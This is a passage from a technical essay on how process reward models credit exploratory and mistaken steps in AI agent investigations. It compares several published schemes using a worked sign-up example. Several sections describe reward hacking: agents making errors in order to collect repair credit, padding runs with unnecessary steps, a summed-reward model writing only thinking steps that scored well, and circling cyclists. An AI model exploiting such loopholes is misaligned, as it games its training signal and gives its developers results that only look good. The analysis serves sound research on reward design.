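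The noise-aware method also gives an error a better label if the solver never acknowledges it. Suppose two continuations from step 5 both find the broken form, but one first admits the misread date and the other never mentions the date again. Only the first contains an explicit correction, so only the first stops counting in step 5's favour. The trained scorer sees nothing after the step it is scoring, so it can't penalize a particular admission, but it learns from labels that have this bias.

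When the correct answer isn't known, a correction is weaker evidence, because models also retract true claims. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) asked two small models 327 questions, then challenged them with other models' arguments. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the correct answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25.1%. The noise-aware method is partly protected because it uses only continuations that ended correctly. In the sign-up case, a judge would have to check the price records to know whether step 7 had corrected an error or introduced one.

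### A score that can recover

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build recovery into the arithmetic. Their scorer tracks p, the probability that the reasoning so far contains no unresolved error. For each step it estimates a break probability, the chance that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability, the chance that it fixes reasoning that was already faulty. Then

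new p = p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair.

If the repair probability is always zero, p can only fall, as it does when a scorer multiplies step scores. When Gan and colleagues tested that version, accuracy dropped by 3.3 percentage points when the scorer guided a step-by-step search for solutions, 2.2 points when it supplied rewards in reinforcement learning, and 0.8 points in best-of-N selection.

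With this formula, the sign-up investigation now scores higher than the shorter one, which stopped while the price rise was still the leading cause. As before, suppose each sound step has a 0.05 chance of introducing an error and step 5 has a 0.95 chance. Suppose also that step 7 has a repair probability of 0.95 and the other steps have zero. Then p is 0.81 after step 4, 0.04 after step 5, 0.95 after step 7 and 0.90 at the end. The shorter investigation still scores 0.77.

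An agent that read the date correctly the first time would finish in six sound steps and score 0.74, less than the agent that misread it and later corrected the error. The second agent scores higher because its repair at step 7 removes the small doubts that had built up over the earlier steps as well as the doubt about the date. I chose these probabilities for illustration, and a trained scorer may not behave so simply, but a generous enough credit for repairs gives an agent a reason to make errors and then repair them.

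Abbasloo and Cheng's training reward avoids this. Their model answers a question, argues against its own answer, and then answers again. Being right both times earns 2 points. Being wrong and then right earns 1 point, or 2 if the counterargument was also wrong, so correcting an error can earn as much as being right both times but never more. Judging the counterargument correctly earns another 0.4 in either case. The reward penalizes replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, guard against a different abuse, inventing errors in correct steps. They have a judge model score a solver's reflections from 0 to 10 and penalize such inventions heavily.

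### Working without a known answer

Yang and colleagues' judge is given the correct answer, and a third rule in its instructions marks the last step by whether it matches that answer. The noise-aware method needs the answer to tell which continuations succeeded, and Gan and colleagues' scorer is trained partly on whether final answers were right. Because all three rely on known answers, none can be applied to the shop unchanged.

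*R2-Write* (2026) covers open-ended writing, where there is no answer to match. It checks whether the problem a model finds in its draft is real, whether the proposed revision fits the rubric (a list of criteria for the piece), and whether the final text includes the revision. Training with a process reward raised scores on these checks and shortened the model's thinking by about 20%, while keeping the gains in writing quality. The last check would also suit investigations, since an agent could rule out the price rise as a cause at step 7 and still blame it in the report.

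### The sign-up case

Suppose the shop later confirms that the phone form was broken, so that both methods can be applied. The marks would look roughly like this:

| Step | Propagation and cessation | Noise-aware labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans to test the tracking fault | Pass | Pass, unless the judge calls it a misleading direction |
| 2. Guesses a column name, gets an error | Unclear | Fail, because step 3 corrects it |
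| 3. Rules the tracking fault out | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Drops it and turns to price | Pass | Pass, with the same risk as step 1 |
| 5. Misreads the date and blames the price rise | Fail | Fail |
| 6. Estimates the sign-ups lost to the price rise | Fail | Fail |
| 7. Finds the misreading and drops price | Pass | Pass |
| 8. Reports the phone form as likeliest | Pass | Pass |

The unclear mark at step 2 matters less here than under the first-error rule. Even if a judge fails the guessed column name, step 3 corrects it and passes, and the later marks don't change.

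Leaving step 2 aside, the agent gets five passes. An agent that read the date correctly would also get five, in two fewer steps. The misreading makes no difference to the score if a developer adds up the passes, but the agent loses two marks out of seven if the developer averages them.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 pass only because they contain no mistake. Error cessation applies only after an error, so it adds no credit when a sound test comes back negative. Ruling out a cause that had a probability of 0.4 scores 1, the same as repeating that sign-ups fell by 30% or flawlessly testing a cause that nobody had reason to suspect.

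## Credit worked back from the final result

In success-based grading, a judge accepts or rejects the final report, and the developer works back from that verdict to credit the steps. This can separate a test that rules out a leading hypothesis from a test that nobody needed, so a dead end can gain or lose credit without containing a mistake. Developers may give every step the trajectory's final reward, estimate how often the trajectory would succeed from each step onwards, or credit each step with the change in that estimate.

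### The same reward for every step

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, a model attempts the same question several times. The developer scores each attempt, subtracts the group's average, and assigns the result to everything the model wrote in that attempt. Suppose the agent investigates the sign-ups eight times and the judge accepts five reports, scoring them 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.625, so every step of an accepted investigation gets +0.375 and every step of a rejected one gets −0.625. (Developers usually also divide by the spread of the scores, which only changes the scale.) If the judge accepts the report at step 8, the misread date and the check of the logs both get +0.375.

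Crediting every step with the final result becomes fairer when averaged over many attempts. Agents that misread dates should write accepted reports less often, so misreading gets a negative average. A harmless dead end turns up about as often in accepted reports as in rejected ones, so its average is close to zero. But the averaging takes many attempts and works only for kinds of step that recur, and a particular dead end in an open-ended investigation may occur only once in training.

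### Counting successful continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. They sampled eight continuations from each step. The soft score is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, and the hard score is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. They trained their scorer on the hard scores because these fitted standard training software.

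When the scorer rewarded each step, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 84.1% of a set of school word problems, compared with 81.8% when the reward came only at the end. On harder competition problems, it solved 33.0% with step rewards and 31.3% with only a final reward.

The hard score often gives credit to blunders as well as dead ends. If a continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. Suppose the agent in the shop has a 0.5 chance of an accepted report before step 5, 0.2 after misreading the date and 0.1 after basing an estimate on the misread date. The misreading would still get a hard score of 1 about 83% of the time, and the estimate about 57% of the time. Sampling more continuations would raise both figures.

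The soft score separates these steps better, but it measures the agent's chance of success after a step rather than what the step contributed. If that chance rises to 0.6 when the agent finds its error at step 7, a further step that only repeats the finding would also score 0.6, more than the 0.5 of a sound step before the misreading. *Math-Shepherd* also ranks a solution by its lowest step score, so a solver can't improve its rank by recovering after a low-scoring step.

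### Credit for the change in expected success

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that actions in agent tasks are not clearly right or wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can go back a page, so the click matters only for how it affects reaching the goal. They built a scorer for three simulated tasks: shopping on a website, moving objects in a grid world and crafting items from recipes. The scorer estimates the chance of success after each action, which they call promise. They call the change from one estimate to the next progress, and the scorer's training also penalises errors in it.

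Their example is an agent that must log in to a website before it can post a comment. Going to the login page takes the agent away from the comment box, so a scorer that measured distance from the target page would mark the action down. An accurate estimate of the chance of success would not fall, because logging in is the only way to post. Progress is the difference between two promise estimates, so it adds no information if those estimates are accurate. Training on progress can make the estimates more accurate, though, and performance dropped under every sampling strategy when Xi and colleagues left it out.

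Xi and colleagues also estimated the chances with less computation. They trained the scorer's earlier estimates to match its later ones, and its last estimate to match the known result, instead of sampling continuations from every step. Continuation sampling used 1.9 times as many tokens on the shopping task and gave worse results. In the largest search they ran on that task, a small model guided by the new scorer succeeded 76.0% of the time, compared with 54.5% with a scorer that gave each step its trajectory's reward. The test had only 100 shopping queries.

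Xi and colleagues mostly use the estimates to choose between actions. If a developer gives each step the change in the estimate as its credit, the credits have a useful property. Write V₀ for the chance of an accepted report at the start and Vₜ for the chance after step t, so that step t gets Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁. Over T steps, the credits add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_T₋₁) = V_T − V₀.

Every estimate between the first and the last appears in the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these estimates cancel. The last estimate, V_T, is 1 or 0 once the judge has decided. The first, V₀, is the same for every attempt at the question, so the total depends only on the verdict.

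With the figures above, the agent's chance is 0.5 before step 5, then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6 after steps 5, 6 and 7. The credits are −0.3 for the misread date, −0.1 for the estimate built on it and +0.5 for the correction, a total of +0.1. Of the +0.5, 0.4 restores what steps 5 and 6 lost, and 0.1 comes from learning that the price rise followed the fall in sign-ups. An agent that read the date correctly would go from 0.5 to 0.6 at step 5 and get the same +0.1 two steps sooner. Making an error and repairing it therefore earns no extra credit, unlike with the repair formula of Gan and colleagues.

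### Why such credits are hard to exploit

Reinforcement learning researchers knew this cancellation well before language models. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards that developers add to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. A developer assigns a number, the potential Φ, to every state the learner can be in. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

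γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the rate at which the learner discounts later rewards. Adding these rewards never changes which behaviour is best. The proof shows that shaping lowers the long-run value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays best. When there is no discounting, the end state must have a potential of zero. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from rescaling, any other kind of extra reward can make a worse behaviour optimal in some tasks.

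Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, illustrates the danger with a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal. If the developer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, riding in circles scores higher than reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Potential-based shaping takes the 3 points back whenever the bicycle moves away from the goal. A bonus for every hypothesis an agent eliminates has the same flaw as the original 3 points if nothing takes it back, because the agent could collect it by proposing causes just to rule them out.

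The natural potential is the expected future reward from a state, which in the shop is the chance of an accepted report. Credit for changes in that chance is therefore safe in the theorem's sense, provided the estimates are accurate. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts from different initial value estimates. The credit can help an agent learn sooner which dead ends are useful for reaching an accepted report, but by the same theorem it can't give a dead end any value beyond that. A developer who wants negative results for their own sake has to make them count in the final verdict.

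### A sound test with a disappointing result

A change in the chance of success partly reflects luck, so the chance can fall at a dead end even when the agent made no mistake. Suppose the chance of an accepted report starts at 0.60, and the agent then plans to compare its sign-up counts with the server logs. If the tracking fault is real (probability 0.4), the comparison will expose it and the chance will rise to 0.9. If not, the chance will be 0.5. Planning the test therefore raises the chance to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66. If the logs then rule out the tracking fault, the chance falls to 0.50.

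| Step | Chance afterwards | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | |
| 1. Plans to test the tracking fault | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| 2. Guesses a column name, gets an error | 0.66 | 0 |
| 3. Rules the tracking fault out | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| 4. Drops it and turns to price | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5. Misreads the date and blames the price rise | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 6. Estimates the sign-ups lost to the price rise | 0.10 | −0.10 |
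| 7. Finds the misreading and drops price | 0.60 | +0.50 |
| 8. Reports, and the judge accepts | 1 | +0.40 |

Step 3 gets a lower score than step 6, the worthless estimate. The estimate of eventual success before step 3 already included the tests the agent was likely to run and the chance that one of them would quickly identify the cause, and step 3 removed that chance. Step 3 did rule out a leading cause, which would raise the chance of a correct guess from 0.4 to 0.5 if the agent had to name the cause immediately.

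Step 3's penalty averages out over many investigations, because the step gets +0.24 when the logs do reveal a fault, and 0.4 × 0.24 − 0.6 × 0.16 = 0. The choice of test gets +0.06 whatever the result. A grader could therefore separate the credit for choosing a test from the luck of its result, which would avoid the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in their students. Xi and colleagues' formula doesn't separate the two, because they assume that an action fully determines what happens next. That assumption suits a simulated shop whose pages always respond in the same way. The answer in an investigation is also fixed, but the agent doesn't know it when choosing the test.

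### Working back from a rubric

All of this requires judging the final result. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to write research reports from web searches, a task with no single correct answer. Each question comes with a rubric, which a judge model uses to score both the report and the research that came before it.

When the agent opens a web page, the judge compares the page with each rubric item and with the support the agent has already collected for that item. Strong new evidence on a core requirement earns 0.5, a partial new clue earns 0.2, and anything else earns nothing. Each search then receives the credit for any pages it found that the agent later opened. It can also earn 0.1 for each rubric item supported by a snippet from a result the agent didn't open. Zhu and colleagues cap the credit for each turn at 1. They add the outcome, again compared with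 the group average, to each research turn's credit.

Every credit is zero or positive at this point. Before training, however, Zhu and colleagues subtract the average credit of all research turns in the group, including those that earned nothing, and divide by the spread. A fruitless search therefore ends up with negative credit. Unless the outcome part outweighs this, training makes the agent less likely to search that way again.

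The judge's instructions restrict credit to evidence that advances a specific rubric item, and exclude evidence that merely helps with the overall question. A page showing that an explanation is false can therefore earn credit if an item asks for that fact or needs it as a premise. Otherwise it earns none, however much it narrowed the search. Pages with no relevant content never earn credit. A fruitless search can still add slightly to the reward, because 5% of the outcome reward grows with the number of tool calls, up to a cap, regardless of what they find.

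In the sign-up investigation, the credit each step gets depends heavily on the rubric. Suppose one item asks whether the fall could be a counting error and another asks whether the timing of the price rise fits. Step 3 then earns 0.5. Step 5 probably also earns 0.5, because the judge looks at the record the agent opened, which shows the true date, not the agent's reading of it. Step 7 earns nothing, because the date is already in the collected evidence. If these seven steps were the whole group, steps 3 and 5 would each get about +1.58 and the other five about −0.63. The correction at step 7 would get the same −0.63 as the guessed column name at step 2, and only the reward for the final report could make up for that low score.

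If the rubric's author knew the phone form was broken and asked only for evidence about the form, steps 3 and 5 would earn nothing, and the credits would no longer distinguish any of the steps. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the rubric items come with trusted evidence, so a person or system had already researched each question. For a new problem, the shop could list in advance the causes a careful analyst should exclude. The agent would then get credit for excluding those, but not for excluding a cause the author hadn't thought of.

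Zhu and colleagues' agent averaged 61.7 points across four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for an agent trained on the same rubrics with one reward for the whole trajectory. The average fell to 59.9 when they also passed each turn's credit back to all earlier turns, slightly reduced at each step, which would give a dead end a share of the credit for whatever followed it. During training, the number of turns per investigation dropped from 13.2 to 7.8. The shorter investigations gathered more evidence per turn and led to better reports under every turn limit they tested, although the agent trained with a single reward had collected slightly more evidence by the twelfth turn.

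### Working back from a hidden checklist

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, use a checklist of analyses in place of a rubric. They built 1,686 data-analysis tasks, each with a hypothesis to test and a hidden graph that specifies the required analyses and their order. If a task requires N analyses, a turn that completes exactly one eligible analysis earns 1/(N + 1), as does a valid final submission. Any other turn earns nothing. Each reward equals the increase in the completed share of the checklist, so it has the form of Ng and colleagues' potential differences. But the agent receives no other rewards, and is trained to complete the checklist.

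This scheme gives full credit for a test with an unfavorable result, as long as the designers expected the test. In one task, the agent examines whether the number of flu-like illnesses in one age group helps predict the total a week later. The checklist includes ten analyses, each worth 1/11. One of them checks whether the model's errors are correlated from week to week. The correlation was 0.96, which is a warning about the model, but the check still earned its 1/11.

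A sensible analysis that isn't on the checklist earns no reward. Xu and colleagues then subtract the average reward of eight attempts at the same turn, so the analysis gets a negative score if any of the other attempts made progress then. The same happens to an analysis done too early or combined with another in one turn.

With this reward, the model completed 56.3% of the tasks in a data-science benchmark, compared with 49.5% when training gave one reward per trajectory. On a benchmark of business data analysis, which is closer to the shop's problem, it scored 17.8%, compared with 38.9% for a specialised model. Xu and colleagues suggest that their training tasks, which test statistical hypotheses, don't transfer to all business work. They also acknowledge that progress through the checklist is only a proxy for scientific quality. The designers derive each checklist from a reference analysis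 with known results, and the shop has no such analysis.

### The case for ignoring dead ends

In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent saves its work at intermediate points and can return to any of them, so its search forms a tree in which some branches are dead ends. A search scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not, with no extra credit for saving, branching or going back.

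The "failure penalty" in their reward applies to tool calls that fail or that the system rejects, not to failed hypotheses. A smaller penalty applies when the agent retrieves something outside its current instruction. Both apply only within successful searches. In the earlier group, where five of eight investigations succeeded, an ordinary step in a successful one gets 1 − 0.625, or +0.375, and an out-of-scope retrieval gets 0.8 − 0.625, or +0.175. A failed call gets 0 − 0.625, or −0.625, as though the whole search had failed. The guessed column name at step 2 would probably count as a failed call, while the misread date at step 5 would get the full +0.375.

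The simple reward was enough for good results on tasks with known answers. On research questions that require evidence from several documents, a small trained model reached 48.8%, compared with 41.5% for a trained agent that kept everything in a single history. Much of the advantage came from the ability to return to saved work, since the same model reached 43.6% before training. It also made more searches and page reads per attempt, 30.4 compared with 5.4.

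Li and colleagues' figures also give little support for rewarding exploration by counting it. Across seven versions trained with different settings, the share of searches that branched ranged from 44% to 83% by the end of training, but accuracy stayed between 44.2% and 48.8% and did not follow the amount of branching. On software repairs, the share of attempts that returned to an earlier state fell from 43.0% to 12.2% with training, while the share of repaired bugs rose from 51.1% to 54.9%. A bonus for every return would have encouraged more returns. Each version was a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

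The case for ignoring dead ends is therefore fairly strong when someone can check the answer. The reward is simple, goes only to what the developer wants, and doesn't encourage pointless exploration. But every branch in a successful search gets the same credit, so only averaging over many attempts can distinguish a branch that eliminated the most likely cause from one that reread the same table. Zhu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues report gains over single rewards, which suggests that finer credit is worth having when someone has prepared a good reference.

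### When the judge is unreliable

For an open-ended report, the judge may be wrong about the result itself, and random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose a judge accepts sound reports with probability a and unsound ones with probability b. If p is the chance that the report will be sound, the chance that the judge accepts it is

a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p.

The credit for a step is therefore the change in p multiplied by a − b. Suppose the chances of a sound report are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, as before, and the judge accepts 80% of sound reports and 40% of unsound ones. The credits for steps 5, 6 and 7 shrink from −0.3, −0.1 and +0.5 to −0.12, −0.04 and +0.20. Their signs are still correct, but training needs more attempts to distinguish them from noise. If the judge accepts both kinds of report equally often, the credits are zero.

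Systematic errors can reverse the credits. For example, a judge might never check dates and might prefer reports that name one cause and give a precise estimate of the damage. The chance of an accepted report might rise from 0.5 before step 5 to 0.8 after the misreading and 0.85 after the estimate, then fall to 0.6 when the agent finds its error and can offer only a likeliest cause. The misreading would get +0.3, the estimate +0.05 and the correction −0.25. These add up to +0.1, the correct total, so checking the total would not reveal the problem. A single reward for the whole trajectory would not fix this, because an agent that never noticed its error would be more likely to have its report accepted, and every step of that report would get credit.

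## Neutral marks and half marks for exploratory steps

Credit inferred from a verdict on the final report is distorted whenever the judge has systematic preferences. A developer who doesn't trust the verdict can ask people or models to mark each step directly. If the only marks are pass and fail, a reasonable step that leads nowhere has to count as either progress or a mistake. Two 2026 schemes for agents add a third mark, as PRM800K did for mathematics, but they use it for different things.

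### A zero for steps that change little

Fan and colleagues mark every agent step in *AgentProcessBench* as +1, 0 or −1. A +1 step is factually correct and clearly advances the task, for example by interpreting a tool's output correctly, fixing an earlier mistake the agent has found, or adding information that "meaningfully reduces task uncertainty". A 0 step is reasonable but has little effect, such as following a valid link to a page that no longer exists, restating what the agent already knew, or doing something with an ambiguous result. A −1 step is false or counterproductive, such as misreading a tool's output, inventing evidence or breaking a policy.

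The clause about uncertainty matters most for dead ends. A negative test result can reduce uncertainty as much as a positive one, so a test can earn +1 even though the hypothesis fails. In the sign-up case, checking the server logs rules out a cause that had a probability of 0.4, so it should get the top mark. Fan and colleagues call the middle mark "neutral or exploratory", which is slightly misleading because, by their definitions, successful exploration earns +1 and only exploration that settles nothing earns 0.

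They also use error propagation, much as Yang and colleagues did for mathematics, so a step that depends on an uncorrected mistake gets −1.

The dataset contains 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks, which test question answering, web research, the use of software functions and customer service. Five models attempted each task, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps in total. Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.767.

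The experts could see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, which may have raised their agreement. When other annotators relabelled 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions, they matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Neither agreement figure is strong evidence about the neutral mark in particular, because neutral steps made up only 2.6% to 10.2% of the total, depending on the benchmark and on whether the attempt succeeded. Annotators could disagree about most of them and still agree on nearly nine steps in ten.

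### Why the middle mark is hard to judge

Fan and colleagues gave the same labelling task to 20 language models. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in 65.8% of trajectories. The researchers examined two models' mistakes in detail and found that both did worst on neutral steps, which they often marked as correct.

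They explain that the value of a neutral step often depends on what happens later, such as whether the agent uses the evidence it found or whether another action would have done as well. But they tell the judge to use only the information available at the time of the step, so it has to score the step when its value may not yet be clear. The judge must also distinguish between kinds of searching that look alike. Opening the twentieth file in a folder could be harmless exploration (0), a pointless repeat (−1) or part of a search that has to be exhaustive (+1).

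Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* that the human annotators worked from complete trajectories, so they may have used hindsight too. Xia and colleagues measured how much seeing the rest of a run changes a judge's verdict. From each of 30 trajectories in *AgentProcessBench*, they took one step that began an error and one earlier correct step. Five judge models then classified each step as wrong or not, once with a record that stopped before the step's result and once with the whole run.

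The later context made no consistent difference to how many of the 30 errors the judges flagged, which was 19 to 21 without it and 15 to 22 with it. It reduced false alarms on correct steps for four of the five judges. Two of them wrongly flagged 9 of the 30 correct steps before seeing the result and only 3 after seeing the whole run. The fifth judge flagged 2 both times. A sound step can apparently look wrong until its result arrives, which is a risk for any unusual test. However, the sample had only 30 trajectories and no neutral steps.

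The same study also shows a risk in trusting judge models' marks. The software that first prepared the records had left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps were blank. One judge usually declined to answer when a step was blank. The other four often called the blank steps errors, including between 7 and 22 of the 27 that the human annotators had marked correct.

Judging gets harder as runs get longer. The trajectories in *AgentProcessBench* average 8.5 steps. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested six frontier models on runs of up to 200 steps, and the strongest found the first mistake in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. They use no neutral mark, but their labels don't penalize exploration. A step counts as an error only if it commits the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence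 available then, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Reading a file is therefore never an error. The drawback is that a useless look at a file and a decisive one get the same mark.

### Labelling in hindsight, predicting in advance

In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid some of the conflict over hindsight by using it to label actions but not to judge them. A language model reads a complete, successful run and labels each action critical, exploratory or noisy. They then train a second model to predict that label from what the agent knew before acting. A label may reflect a lucky result, but the second model's prediction can't depend on how the action it is judging turned out.

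An action counts as exploratory if its result rules out a plausible branch, reduces uncertainty that matters to the task or provides useful verification. An action that gets an uninformative response doesn't qualify, because it rules nothing out. Sun and colleagues would therefore probably put the check of the server logs in the middle category, while Fan and colleagues would give it the top mark.

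Exploratory actions, the middle category, were again the hardest to classify. On 3,000 decisions, the trained model's F1 was 81.1 for noisy actions, 68.1 for critical ones and 62.3 for exploratory ones. It correctly labelled 68% of the exploratory actions, and 57.5% of the actions it labelled exploratory were correct.

Confusing critical actions with exploratory ones does no harm in their system, because it lets the agent carry out both and replaces only noisy actions. Averaged over six benchmarks, agents guided this way scored 3.2 to 6.7 points higher than agents guided by the best alternative method. Using the marks to stop bad actions avoids having to decide how much a good exploratory action is worth. Training on a numerical reward requires that decision, since every mark has to become a number.

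### Choosing between attempts by their marks

Fan and colleagues tested their marks in best-of-8 selection on web research questions. A judge model first selects the attempts it judges successful, then uses the step marks to choose among them. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode as the judge, this method selected a correct answer for 64.2% of questions, compared with 56.6% when the judge used only its verdict on the final result.

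They tried two simple ways of turning step marks into a ranking, the number of +1 steps and the share of steps marked +1. The share did better with all five judge models. Both measures treat 0 and −1 the same, so a neutral mark doesn't protect an attempt when attempts are ranked. A missing web page lowers an attempt's share as much as fabricated evidence does.

Removing error propagation, so that the judge marked each step independently, had mixed effects. The 64.2% fell to 50.9%. With Gemini 3 Flash it fell from 58.5% to 52.8%, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning it rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. All these percentages fit a test of 53 questions, which would make the changes seven, three and two questions. Fan and colleagues conclude that propagation helps when the judge can reliably trace what depends on an error. The seven-question drop gives some support for this, but the other two changes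 could easily be noise. The explanation also makes sense for dead ends, since with propagation a judge that mistakes a sound detour for an error will also fail the steps that build on it.

Grading agents by their share of correct steps can favor those that stop early. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models that attempted the tasks, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop on difficult tasks before it had time to accumulate errors. Partly for this reason, Fan and colleagues report the accuracy of the first error, which doesn't depend on how long a run continues. But this measures the judge, and a developer choosing between agents' reports still needs a score for the agent.

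### Half marks for errors that an agent can fix

Qiu and colleagues began with a pilot study on part of DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions. They sampled up to 16 attempts at each question and used three general-purpose process reward models to choose among them. One of these, ThinkPRM, raised accuracy from 32.67% for a single attempt to 40.00%, but none of the three beat a simple majority vote over the answers. This was partly because they scored recoverable errors too low, so a search that discards low-scoring branches would drop the agent just before it could read the error message and try again.

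DataPRM, a scorer with 4 billion parameters, can run code on the data before marking a step. It gives 1 to a step that is logically sound and directly advances the solution. It gives 0.5 to a step with a minor error, such as a syntax mistake or a wrong file path, that produces feedback the agent can use to correct it. It gives 0 to a step with a fundamental flaw or fabrication that makes recovery impossible.

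A larger language model assigned the training labels, guided by examples that human experts had checked. People then checked 100 steps by hand and found 86% of the labels correct. Weighted kappa, which penalizes confusing 0 with 1 more than confusing 0 with 0.5, was 0.83.

Qiu and colleagues compared DataPRM with the same design without the half mark. The table gives accuracy on DABStep when each scorer picks the best of N attempts. The last column converts the gains into numbers of questions, assuming a 450-question test, which is consistent with the scores.

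| N | Without half marks | With half marks | Extra questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.67% | 37.11% | 2 |
| 8 | 38.00% | 39.77% | 8 |
| 16 | 39.77% | 40.89% | 5 |

The half marks gave small gains at all three pool sizes, of 0.44, 1.77 and 1.12 percentage points. Running code to check the data, the scorer's other main advantage, had added 2.89, 1.33 and 0.88 points, so the half marks added slightly more from eight attempts upwards. This may be because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct attempt with a fumble in it, which a scorer without half marks would reject.

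### What averaging does to a half mark

For reinforcement learning, Qiu and colleagues combine the step scores with the final result:

total reward = (1 − β) × outcome + β × (average step score),

with β set to 0.5. They also replace the last step's score with the outcome whenever the two differ, so that the agent doesn't get conflicting signals about its final answer. A model with 7 billion parameters trained this way scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two other data-analysis benchmarks. Both scores were higher than those of the same model trained only on outcomes.

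The model trained only on outcomes also settled into a narrower range of responses. After 200 steps, the entropy of its outputs, a measure of their variety, had dropped to about 0.12, and its reward stopped rising. With step scores, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign of more thorough exploration. They didn't repeat the training with a scorer that lacked half marks, so it's unclear whether the half marks caused the difference.

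The formula still penalizes a fumble, but a half mark carries half the penalty of a zero. An agent that takes eight steps, seven with full marks and one with a half mark, averages 7.5/8 = 0.9375. Eight full marks average 1, and seven full marks and a zero average 0.875. After multiplying by β, the fumble lowers the total reward by about 0.03.

That small penalty is often a sensible incentive. If the agent in the sign-up investigation had read the column list before running its query, steps 2 and 3 would have averaged 1 instead of 0.75. But sometimes no list exists, and the only way to learn how a system behaves is to try something and see what error comes back. In that case every agent has to make some failed attempts, and can avoid the penalty only by not investigating.

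The average also depends on the length of the investigation. If the agent with the half mark adds eight sound but unnecessary steps, its average rises from 0.9375 to 15.5/16, or about 0.97. A mistake therefore lowers the average less in a long investigation, which gives an agent a mild reason to add routine queries after making one.

Adding the scores would be much worse, because a fumble would raise the total. Seven faultless steps would earn 7, and the same seven steps plus a fumble would earn 7.5. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model trained with summed rewards in mathematics that learned to write only thinking steps, which scored well but never solved the problem. Multiplying the scores, or taking the lowest, would be too harsh, because either rule would give the eight-step investigation 0.5 for a single wrong column name.

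### When the discount grows back

Qiu and colleagues use GRPO with four attempts at each question and divide by the spread of the group's rewards, which can undo the leniency of the half mark. Suppose all four attempts find the right answer in eight steps, but one contains a fumble. The total rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.97. After the division, the three clean attempts get about +0.58 each and the one with the fumble gets −1.73.

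The −1.73 doesn't depend on the size of the gap, because the spread of the scores grows with the gap. If the scorer had given the fumble 0 instead of 0.5, the fourth attempt would have scored 0.94 and still received −1.73. On questions where every attempt succeeds, one fumble is therefore penalised as heavily as a fundamental error would be.

The effect is much weaker when outcomes differ. Suppose two attempts succeed, one of them with a fumble, and two others are sound until a wrong final answer. The clean success gets +1.06, the fumbling success gets +0.94 and the failures get −1.00, so the half mark lowers the score only slightly. The scheme penalizes fumbles most on easy questions, which may be tolerable since an agent has less to discover there. But in open-ended work, a judge that accepts nearly every report makes every question look easy, so fumbles are penalized heavily on all of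 them.

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a finer scale, with nine kinds of step, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. They give +0.15 for completing a sub-goal, +0.05 for reversing an earlier wrong action, 0 for an ordinary step and −0.15 for a wrong action whose result matters later. They average the step scores so that a run doesn't score higher just for being longer, then multiply the average by 2 and add the result to a score for the whole attempt.

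On this scale, an error and its repair add up to −0.10, so an agent can't gain by making mistakes and fixing them, as it could under Gan and colleagues' repair formula. A step gets −0.05 if it is a detour, carries out a wrong strategy, or continues past a clear error message. If steps are judged by what turned out to be best, a sensible approach that fails could count as a wrong strategy and get the same mark as ignoring an error message.

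Averaged over six settings, agents trained with this judge succeeded on new tasks 3.3 percentage points more often than agents trained with the benchmark's own automatic checks. That difference reflects the whole judge, and the step scores were only one part of it.

### What the middle mark pays for

Fan and colleagues give a zero mainly to steps that contain no mistake but achieve little, while Qiu and colleagues give a half mark to steps that contain a mistake but from which the agent learns something. Both are middle marks, and neither fits a dropped hypothesis well.

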